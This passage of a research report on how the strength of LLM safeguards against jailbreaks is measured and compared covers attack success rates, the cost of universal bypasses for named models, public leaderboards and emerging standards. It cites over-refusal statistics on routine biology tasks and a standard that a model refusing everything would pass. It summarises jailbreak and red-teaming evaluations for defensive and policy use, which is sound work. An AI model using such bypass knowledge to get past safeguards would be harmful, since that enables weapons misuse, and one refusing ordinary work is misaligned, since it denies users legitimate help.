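The two cases conflict less if testers treat attacks, attempts, requests and domains separately. An attacker chooses which attack to use and how often to try, up to the limits of money and detection, so it makes sense to report the attacker's best result over attacks and attempts within a stated budget. The attacker's project largely determines the requests and the domain, so the average over requests estimates how much of the project a bypass would help with. Someone who wants a biological weapon gains nothing from a cheap bypass for cyberattacks, so separate figures for each domain are more useful than any summary. Grok's minimum of $102, for example, is the price for an attacker interested in chemical weapons.

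Under this rule, the maximum over attacks still depends on the testers' effort. One compromise is to report a high quantile, such as the 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of results exceed. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach with image classifiers. It trains them to withstand most small changes to an image instead of all of them, because training for every change can make a classifier worse at ordinary images.

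The table applies several summaries to the 36 configurations that Maple and colleagues tested on Mistral-7B.

| Summary | ASR |
|---|---|
| Median configuration | 2% |
| Mean | 16% |
| 90th percentile | 63% |
| Best configuration | 81% |
| Union of all 36 | 100% |

The 90th percentile is less sensitive to a single lucky result than the maximum is, but testers can lower it by adding useless attacks. Adding 100 configurations that never worked would lower it from 63% to 12%, while the best configuration and the union would stay the same.

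A quantile over attackers is harder to distort this way. If a thousand people each ran the random search from the earlier example, which costs $64 on average, about a hundred would find a bypass within 11 candidates, for about $7. The average cost would matter more to a developer worried about one particular group.

Another compromise is to report the union over a stated set of attacks. This is still a worst case, but the published list shows readers what the testers tried and lets others run the same attacks on another system. Maple and colleagues recommend that defenders use the union to decide what to patch, and want researchers to publish it with the best and mean ASRs and the result for each configuration. This takes almost no extra testing, since researchers who report the best configuration have already run the others.

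How quickly the union grows as configurations are added is also informative. On Mistral-7B, the six strongest configurations together covered 95% of requests, and the other 30 added only five points. When the union has almost stopped growing, more variations of the same attack would probably succeed on few new requests, though a different kind of attack might still succeed on many. Maple and colleagues plot this growth by adding the most useful configuration first. An attacker who didn't know all the results in advance would need more tries to reach the same coverage.

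Testers should also compare a union over 36 attacks with the result of sending each plain request 36 times. In Luo and Han's tests, 36 plain tries succeeded on 94% of requests to Vicuna and 6% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A union near 100% would therefore be strong evidence that the attacks help against Claude, but very weak evidence that they help against Vicuna.

Testers can report the weakest domain beside the mean. Grok's result would then read "at least $2,962 on average, $102 in the weakest domain", and the gap would show readers that the protection is uneven. Which domain is weakest depends partly on the method, since FAR.AI's simpler calculation makes cyber the cheapest at $24. The weakest domain also tends to look worse than it is. If five domains all had a true ASR of 10% and testers sent 72 requests in each, the highest of the five measured rates would average about 14% by chance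 alone. Testers can check for this by running new requests in the domain that came out weakest.

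## When do different metrics rank the same defenses differently?

Metrics that measure different things, such as the cost of a bypass, the number of topics it opens and the days needed to fix it, can rank the same two defenses in opposite orders. For example, two defenses might cover the same domain, which testers have divided into 100 topics. Defense A costs $1,000 to bypass, but the bypass opens all 100 topics and the developer takes 20 days to fix it. Defense B costs $300 to bypass, but the bypass opens only ten topics and the developer fixes it in a day.

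| Metric | Defense A | Defense B | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first bypass | $1,000 | $300 | A |
| Topics opened by one bypass | 100 | 10 | B |
| Cost per topic | $10 | $30 | B |
| Time to fix | 20 days | 1 day | B |
| Share of time exposed, if each patch holds for 40 days | 33% | 2% | B |

The last row assumes that both systems' patches hold equally long. This favours B, because A costs more to break and so should also last longer between breaks. By the earlier formula for exposure, A is exposed less of the time than B only if its patches hold more than 20 times as long. If time to re-break rose in proportion to cost, A's patches would hold about 3.3 times as long as B's, or 133 days, and A would still be exposed 13% of the time.

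A looks stronger when measured by the cost of the first bypass, but which defense costs an attacker more to break depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who needs 30 topics and can aim the search at them would spend $900 on three bypasses of B, slightly less than the $1,000 for one bypass of A. Anyone who needs more than 30 topics would pay less to break A. An attacker who needs one specific topic and can't aim the search has a 10% chance of opening it with each bypass of B, so they should expect to need ten bypasses for $3,000, three times the cost of breaking A.

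### When the order can't change

No sensible metric will rank A behind B if A is at least as good at every budget, on every request and in every period. To make this exact, let $q_A(i,b,t)$ be the probability that an attacker with budget $b$ gets a useful answer to request $i$ from a system with defense A during period $t$, and define $q_B$ in the same way. The condition is

$$q_A(i,b,t) \le q_B(i,b,t) \quad \text{for all } i, b, t$$

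If each success probability for defense A is no higher than the matching one for defense B, a weighted average of A's probabilities can't exceed the same average for B, as long as no weight is negative. A therefore does at least as well as B on ASR at any budget and on severity-weighted coverage, whatever severities the graders choose. The same holds for the expected number of attempts before the first success, because a lower chance of success at every budget means more attempts on average.

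Conversely, if A is worse than B for even one combination of request, budget and period, a metric that puts all its weight on that combination ranks A behind B. In the example, each defense is worse than the other for some combination. An attacker with $500 can break B but not A, while an attacker with $1,000 gets 100 topics from A and at most 30 from B. Similarly, when two defenses' success-versus-budget curves cross, each defense is worse than the other at some budgets.

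Some common metrics can reverse the order even when the condition holds. One is the median number of attempts, counted only over requests where the attack succeeded. Suppose one defense fails quickly on three requests, and another fails just as quickly on the same three and more slowly on 87 others. The first defense can look weaker because its median is lower.

Differences and ratios between two conditions can mislead in the same way. A model that gives unsafe answers to 1% of plain requests and 10% of attacked ones has an MLCommons resilience gap of nine points. A model that gives unsafe answers to 12% and 20% has a smaller gap of eight points, although it is less safe both with and without an attack.

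Testers can't prove that the condition holds, because they never try every budget or every request. A single request that B blocks and A answers is enough to disprove it, but in a test with hundreds of requests, a few such exceptions may be the judge's mistakes.

### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Neither Grok 4.3 nor Grok 4.5 has stronger safeguards in every domain. Timm and colleagues tested both models on the 500 attacks chosen by their experienced tester. In biology, ten of the attacks were universal bypasses of Grok 4.3 and none were of Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal bypasses as Grok 4.3 or more. Grok 4.5 also had more universal bypasses in total under random search.

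A developer could accurately say that Grok 4.5 eliminated every known universal bypass in biology, even though it is easier to break overall than the previous version. Someone who thinks an engineered pathogen is far worse than any other harm on the list should prefer Grok 4.5, but a bank worried about ransomware has no reason to, because cyber is one of the domains that didn't improve.

The two tests had similar conditions. Both models ran at their highest reasoning level, and the tests took place two weeks apart. Grok 4.3 had a shorter reply limit than Grok 4.5, but that limit cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses. Both models faced the same attacks, so luck in choosing the attacks doesn't explain the fall from ten to none.

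The size of the improvement is less certain. The ten bypasses might have stopped working almost completely on Grok 4.5, or each might have dropped from 55 successes to 53, just below the threshold of 54. The count would be the same either way, but an attacker with a biology project would hardly notice the second change. Comparing average coverage before and after would show which one happened.

### Scoring attacks and defenses on several metrics

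In *SoK*, a survey published in May, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced Security Cube, a framework that scores attacks on seven metrics, defenses on three and automated judges on four. They applied it to 13 attacks, five defenses and four judges, and they report that the results "often contradict conclusions drawn from ASR alone".

Different metrics can also rank attacks differently. An attack can have a high attack success rate (ASR) in one run and fail to reproduce it in the next, so its ranking depends on whether the testers measured stability. Two attacks can also have similar ASRs but exploit different weaknesses, so a patch for one may do nothing against the other.

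Transfer between models, another property Xu and colleagues want testers to measure, can also reverse a ranking. If one attack succeeds on 90% of requests to a particular model and 10% elsewhere, and another succeeds on 60% everywhere, that model's developer should address the first attack before the second, but the second is the bigger problem for the industry as a whole.

Defenses also differ in what they cost the developer. Xu and colleagues point out that retraining a model takes a lot of computing upfront but adds little to the cost of each query. Many defenses that avoid retraining instead run extra checks on every query, so the cheaper option depends on traffic. If retraining costs $100,000 and an extra check costs a tenth of a cent, the check is cheaper up to 100 million queries. A developer with five models would have to retrain each one, which raises the break-even point to 500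 million queries across all five. Ranking defenses by ASR alone leaves out these costs, which may decide which defense a company can afford.

Security Cube's results don't cover attackers who can retrain the target model, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can.

### How public trackers compare

Several organisations publish running comparisons of models, but their scores measure different things. The newest comparison is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026 by a company that benchmarks AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals. Another tracker, the security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, describes its main score as a measure of how vulnerable a model is to common bypasses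 and prompt injection.

| Tracker | What it ranks models by | Attacks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Cost of finding a universal bypass | Fixed combinations of known techniques | Current flagship models of four developers, July 2026 |
| Gray Swan | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks | 54 models, newest results from November 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | Common adversarial techniques, in one of five tests | 56 models, December 2026 |
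| F5 | Resistance to common bypasses and prompt injection | Common attacks | Regular editions |

The same model can rank very differently on different trackers. FAR.AI found no universal bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with either random or expert search, so the model tied with the strongest in the study. But in one edition of F5's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 65.35, well below the leaders.

The metrics probably explain much of the disagreement between F5's and FAR.AI's results. Dozens of attacks could each get a model to give harmful answers to a third of the requests, and none would count as a universal bypass under FAR.AI's 75% threshold. F5's score also includes prompt injection, which FAR.AI didn't test.

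Grok has the opposite pattern. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests, but Grok 4.7 came third in another edition of the F5 tracker, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 (98.00) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (94.61). Grok 4.7 is newer, so its safeguards may be better, or the difference could come from the attacks. The entry is also for Grok 4.7 at its "High" setting. Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to bypass when they reason for longer, so the setting can affect a ranking.

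### What each tracker's metric rewards

Gray Swan's metric, the chance of success per attempt, can distinguish models that have the same lower bound on cost under FAR.AI's metric. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same lower bound in every domain, and all four current models have the same one in biology. The chance of success per attempt can still differ between two models when neither has a universal bypass. In November, Gray Swan measured it for chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. The three models rank in the same order in both domains, but Gemini's rate is about four times Astra's for chemical weapons and only about twice Astra's for biological weapons.

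One attempt is a very small budget. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models. In one set of results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at least once. The average was about 1,260 messages per person, but the typical participant probably sent far fewer, because a few very active people tend to dominate such totals. The share of people who succeed and the share of attempts that succeed could rank two models differently if skilled participants concentrated on one of them.

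The Artificial Analysis score can rank models in the opposite order from ASR because it also counts harmless requests. For example, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones lets through a tenth as many harmful requests as a model that refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a simple weighted average, however, the first model scores higher only if refusals of harmful requests get more than about 80% of the weight.

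Over-caution on this scale is realistic. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a test of 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard in apparently ordinary research. The 16 systems tested, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. xAI, which develops Grok, reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing the hazardous tasks and at completing the routine ones.

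That result does not necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's. Biology was the only domain in which FAR.AI found no universal bypass of Grok 4.5, so a good biology score for its successor is consistent with that finding. LatchBio's test also measures whether a model notices a hidden hazard, while FAR.AI's measures whether known techniques get past the safeguards once the hazard is plain, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

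Rankings can also depend on which version of a system is tested. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. An open-weight model could therefore rank much higher on a tracker that tested the developer's hosted service, where classifiers may be running.

A hosted model's safeguards can change even when its name doesn't. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. Two trackers that tested the same model a month apart may therefore have tested different safeguards. Running both tests on the same day would show how much of any difference in their results comes from the method.

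### Rankings that hold up

Large differences between models often persist when the method changes. FAR.AI ranked the models in the same order under every setting it tried. For example, in the four domains where both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 had universal bypasses, Gemini cost 1.9 to 3.0 times as much to break as Grok with the screen and 2.1 to 6.5 times as much without it.

The order changed where the gaps were smaller. For an attacker who screens candidates, chemistry is the cheapest Gemini domain to attack at $307, followed by explosives at $316. Without the screen, chemistry is third at $3,300, behind explosives at $1,900 and radiological and nuclear weapons at $2,800. The two methods agree on the order of only four of the six pairs of domains. The screen cut the cost almost elevenfold in chemistry and sixfold in explosives, probably because it ruled out more of the chemistry candidates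 after a few attempts. Grok's domains kept the same order under both methods.

The order of developers was fairly stable across model generations. In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal bypasses, and neither did their successors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while both versions of Grok had many. OpenAI's models also did better than Google's in both FAR.AI's July results and Gray Swan's November results, even though the two tests used different models, attacks and metrics. This is better evidence of a real difference than agreement between two settings of the same test.

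FAR.AI's ranking of the four models stayed the same in every setting, so it doesn't depend on how the team converted its results into dollars. The unchanged order is weaker evidence than the number of settings suggests, though, because every setting used the same attacks, requests and judge. An adaptive attacker might find a different order. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two strongest models, also shared the same lower bound throughout, so the four models occupied only three places and the results can't show which one's safeguards would fail first.

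## Is there an agreed standard for reporting safeguard strength?

There is no agreed standard, although several organisations have proposed one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, states that there is "no agreed way" to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. The main official texts in Europe and the United States don't name a metric, so developers choose their own, and one company's choice can change between models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported that finding a universal bypass took six hours of expert work, while OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-6 Astra was a refusal rate of 91.5%.

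Standards for reporting dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do for an attacker, are further along than those for safeguard strength. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemistry and biology tests, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Reporting on safeguards is harder to standardise because test results also depend on who attacks the safeguards and how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about which combination of safeguards is best, because measuring how well they resist new attacks is "an active research area".

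Existing proposals differ on what developers should report: a documented argument, a single score, a pass-or-fail result, or a set of figures for each product version.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute wrote its principles for safeguard evaluation before February 2025, along with a template of questions for developers to answer. They describe a process with five steps:

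1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The institute also wants developers to name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make.
2. The developer lists its safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
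3. The developer gathers evidence, such as attacks by human testers on the whole system or on single layers, static tests on existing sets of requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce some of this evidence or review it.
4. The developer plans regular retests, because people will find new bypasses after release.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. The institute encourages developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and to publish a redacted version.

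The five-step process leaves the choice of measurements to the developer. Suppose two companies both require their safeguards to stop a novice from getting help with a biological weapon. One reports an attack success rate of 2% on 500 fixed prompts, and the other reports that five experts found no universal bypass in 40 hours each. Both followed the process, but nobody could tell from the results which company has the stronger safeguards. Specifying the type of attacker still helps, because a reader can then ask whether 40 hours is a serious obstacle for that attacker.

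### Turning testing effort into an estimate of risk

The AI Security Institute worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT to write an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In the example, a hypothetical developer has testers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to get past them. It then combines that estimate with tests of the model's capabilities and an analysis of likely attackers in an "uplift model", which estimates how much real-world misuse the safeguards would prevent.

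A much simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose $N$ people a year would like to use the model to cause a disaster, and an unguarded model would raise each one's chance of succeeding by $\Delta p$. If a share $s(h)$ of them would keep trying for the $h$ hours that a bypass takes, then

$$\text{extra disasters per year} = N \times \Delta p \times s(h)$$

With 200 such people and a rise from 0.1% to 1% in each one's chance of success, the results are as follows.

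| Hours needed for a bypass | Share who would persist | Expected extra disasters per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no safeguards) | 100% | 1.8 |
| 30 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.036 |

If the developer has decided to accept no more than 0.05 a year, safeguards that take experts 100 hours to bypass are good enough and those that take 30 hours are not, so the threshold for expert hours follows from a stated level of risk.

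The weakest part of the estimate is the share of people who would persist, because testing a safeguard doesn't measure it. If 20% would keep going for 100 hours, the estimate rises tenfold to 0.36. Bypasses can also spread. If a working bypass is public for a tenth of the year and anyone can use it without effort during that time, the expected number rises from 0.036 to about 0.21, well above the limit.

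In the institute's example, the developer addresses the spread of bypasses by continuing to measure risk after release, through further testing or a programme that pays people to report bypasses. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the hypothetical developer tests each one separately and combines the results. If refusal training takes 20 hours to defeat and a classifier takes 30, defeating both might take 50 hours, or only 30 if the same technique works on both.

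The institute presents its safety case as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons's benchmark produces a single figure, the resilience gap, defined as the fall in a model's share of safe responses under attack. The first version, 0.5, came out in October 2025. MLCommons tested 39 text models on 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm, and tested five models that also accept images on 400 prompts in five categories. Each model received one of five grades, from poor to excellent, based on its share of safe responses. Under attack, 35 of the 39 text models got a lower grade. MLCommons's *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that safety scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points for text models and 25.27 for models that accept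 images. It also reports that attacks succeeded against all the models, so the four text models that kept their grades may have lost points without dropping a grade.

These results describe a group of models and can't help a buyer choose between them. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish et al., 2025) tested only open-weight models and reported the results anonymously, which is MLCommons's policy for benchmarks still in development. It also took its prompts from a practice set that developers can use, not from the set that MLCommons holds back to discourage training on the test. Training on the practice prompts would probably improve a model's score on plain requests more than its score under attack, which would widen the measured gap.

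Goel and colleagues want companies to use the gap for internal decisions, and connect it to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI systems. Each company would set its own maximum acceptable gap for each category of harm before releasing a model, and retest whenever the model changes or a new class of attack appears. For auditors, it would keep the test version, the settings, a log of every prompt and response, the results by category, and a record of which safeguards it chose and why.

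Limiting only the gap between a model's safety scores on plain requests and under attack could encourage the wrong changes, because making the model safer only on plain requests widens the gap. A company would also need to meet a minimum score under attack.

MLCommons released a full version 1.0 in 2026. In February of that year it published a taxonomy of attacks, which it described as groundwork and not as a benchmark release. The taxonomy puts each attack in exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model. Without such a taxonomy, organisations test different sets of attacks and can't easily show an auditor that they have covered the full range.

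The taxonomy could change scores considerably. Suppose a test has eight variations of one type of attack, each with an ASR of 5%, and two variations of another type, each with 60%. The average over the ten attacks is 16%, but the average over the two types is 32.5%. Testers can lower the average over attacks, but not the average over types, by adding variations of the less successful type. MLCommons also recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each type of attack, since an overall error rate can hide a type that the judge consistently gets wrong.

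### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, published in July 2026, comes closest to setting a pass mark. Timm and colleagues listed 67 publicly known techniques and developed a method for combining them. To pass, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found combination from reliably getting harmful help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons or with cyberattacks. In tests using the 75% threshold for a universal bypass, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

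Timm and colleagues don't regard a pass as evidence that a model is secure, but a fail shows that it lacks defenses other developers have already publicly described and deployed. The developer could therefore have prevented the failure with better engineering. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems and use the results to decide which models to test more closely.

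The standard leaves out adaptive attacks and doesn't assess accuracy or capability gain. It covers only five domains, and the tests used ordinary chat, not tasks in which a model acts over many steps. The tests also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass.

A pass also depends on which attacks are tested, because a random search can miss a rare universal bypass. The 500 expert-chosen combinations reduce this risk, but a different expert might have chosen others.

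FAR.AI also tests models for developers, including OpenAI, whose model was one of the two strongest. Timm and colleagues gave all the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct factual errors. The best check on FAR.AI's independence would be for other groups to repeat the test. Governments, developers and established researchers can ask for the unredacted report.

### Separate figures for each deployment

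The GovAI report focuses on biology and makes seven recommendations. Under these, developers would report results on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk and the share of harmless prompts that the safeguards block. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward, which would cover the effort needed for a bypass and the jailbreak tax.

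The report also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because a company may apply different safeguards to its chat app, its developer service and its access programme for approved scientists. A single figure might cover only the best protected of these. The report further recommends that developers explain how their safeguards become stricter as a model becomes more useful for biology, and how they reassess those safeguards after new findings.

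GovAI's researchers sketch a preliminary framework of "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all the layers, including access controls and monitoring, into a rating against different kinds of attacker. Such a rating would be easy to use, but two systems could share a level for different reasons, a drawback Nguyen and colleagues also saw in merged scores.

In August 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) described a working group on biology evaluations whose first line of work is making results comparable. The group treats a result as describing one system tested under one procedure. The system includes the model and its instructions, settings, tools and safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the testers' access and resources, the scoring, and the baseline for comparison.

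SecureBio has adopted AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio's testers examine versions of a model that are as close as possible to the one the public will use. This matters because the version that testers attack may not be the one released, as with the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5. The testers also ask for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what a successful attacker would gain.

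### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The field has not yet agreed on standardised protocols for safeguards. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and those that sign commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, including bypass attempts. Neither text sets an ASR, a cost or a number of expert hours that would count as robust enough.

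The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which lets organisations choose their own metrics. Goel and colleagues map the MLCommons results onto its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), but many other measures would fit the framework equally well. In its 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, NIST recommends testing whether attackers can get around the safeguards but does not specify a level of resistance.

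The newest official commitments are in the accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. The signatories include SpaceX, whose AI business develops Grok and which is not listed as a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

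On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for AI labs' voluntary pledges, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The labs are to form an internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

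The published commitments don't name a metric for safeguards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement describing controls that monitor the alignment of models so that they don't access systems in unexpected ways. Stopping users from getting past safeguards is a different problem, though the accord's wording on biology and chemistry could cover both. If each company writes its own minimum standard, six auditors could approve six sets of safeguards that can't be compared. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could choose common measures at those meetings.

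### Public rubrics, independent grading and fix times

Some of the most useful figures depend on reports of bypasses after release, and most developers publish little about these. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave proposed changes in August 2026. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report bypasses. Both companies require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement for weapons-related bypasses, and Anthropic's covers even those it has already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber bypasses of Claude Fable 5 is unpaid but open to anyone, and participants can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company.

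Barton-Cooper reports that in October 2025 he sent the developer of Grok a universal bypass, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. An outsider counting published bypasses would have missed this one.

They want developers to make four changes at once:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix and can warn governments and other affected companies
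- publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside specialist to grade a bypass
- accept reports all year and for all severe kinds of misuse
- share data on bypasses and fixes with other developers

If a developer grades bypass reports itself, researchers could appeal its ratings to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. A developer that routinely marked severe bypasses as minor would leave a visible record.

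Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse as a longer-term measure. Researchers would report a bypass once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, notify every affected company and government body, and allow a limited time for a fix before publication. For each model, it would then publish the number of bypasses, their severity and the time taken to fix them. They base the idea on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

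A clearinghouse would also improve the measurement of fix times by recording when each report arrived, so developers couldn't count only from when they accepted that a bypass was real.

Without such data, outside graders must rely on what companies disclose about their processes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment. FAR.AI's tests that summer found universal bypasses in only one of the three companies' flagship models, Google's. Both results can be right, since a company's methods for assessing risk differ from the strength of its safeguards.

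### Reasons for secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main reason for confidentiality, that attackers can use a bypass if its details become public before the fix. Their organization, FAR.AI, removes details of working attacks from its public reports. The AI Security Institute also accepts that some safeguard details are commercially sensitive and that developers needn't share them with everyone.

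Other reasons are more open to dispute. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google rejects disclosure programmes for bypasses because fixing a bypass takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses after a few examples, and experiments by Peng and colleagues partly support this. Developers may also fear lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a company's records of its models' risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives the company a reason not to acknowledge a report.

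The danger to the public justifies keeping prompts secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold totals. A company can reveal that it fixed nine bypasses in a median of four days without helping anyone repeat them. However, attackers could use a current count of open bypasses in biology to decide where to look. Companies can avoid this by publishing the figures after the fixes.

### When a metric becomes a target

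Developers who aim at a fixed metric may improve their score without improving the safeguard, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a developer cuts the coverage of its only universal bypass from 80% to 70%. Under FAR.AI's threshold, the number of universal bypasses falls from one to zero, but an attacker loses only an eighth of the answers the bypass used to give.

A developer could also train its classifiers on the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's list and remain vulnerable to others. A minimum standard is partly meant to encourage such training, since blocking known techniques is worth doing. It becomes a problem if buyers or governments take a pass as proof of general strength. FAR.AI makes memorisation harder by combining the techniques at random, and plans to revise the standard as attacks change. Each revision will make older results harder to compare with new ones.

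MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, which reduces this risk but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks are a fair sample. Sharing them with a few trusted reviewers, as FAR.AI does with its unredacted report, is a reasonable compromise.

Reporting several measures together also makes them harder to game. A developer can lower its ASR by refusing more requests, but its refusal rate on ordinary requests will then rise. It can make a bypass more expensive by raising the price of its model, but the bypass will still take the same number of expert hours.

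### A reporting checklist

The checklist combines what these documents ask for or do in their own tests. None of them includes every item.

| What to report | Source |
|---|---|
| What the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions | AI Security Institute, principles |
| The exact system tested, including settings, tools and safeguards | NTI |
| The testers' access and resources, the scoring method and the baseline | NTI |
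| Separate results for each major way of offering the model | *Towards a Common Standard* |
| Results on shared benchmarks for each type of risk, with the refusal rate on harmless requests | *Towards a Common Standard* |
| Scores on the same requests with and without an attack | Goel and colleagues |
| The judge's error rates for each type of attack | MLCommons |
| The number of universal bypasses in each domain, the threshold, and the cost of finding one | Timm and colleagues |
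| The effort that a malicious user would need, and the level of risk that this implies | AI Security Institute, safety case |
| How well the model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards | *Towards a Common Standard* |
| Which evidence outsiders produced or reviewed | AI Security Institute, principles |
| The number of bypasses reported after release, their severity by a public rubric, and the time to fix | Gleave and Barton-Cooper |
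| When the developer will retest, and which changes trigger an earlier test | AI Security Institute, principles; Goel and colleagues |
| The version of the test, with logs that an auditor can check | Goel and colleagues |
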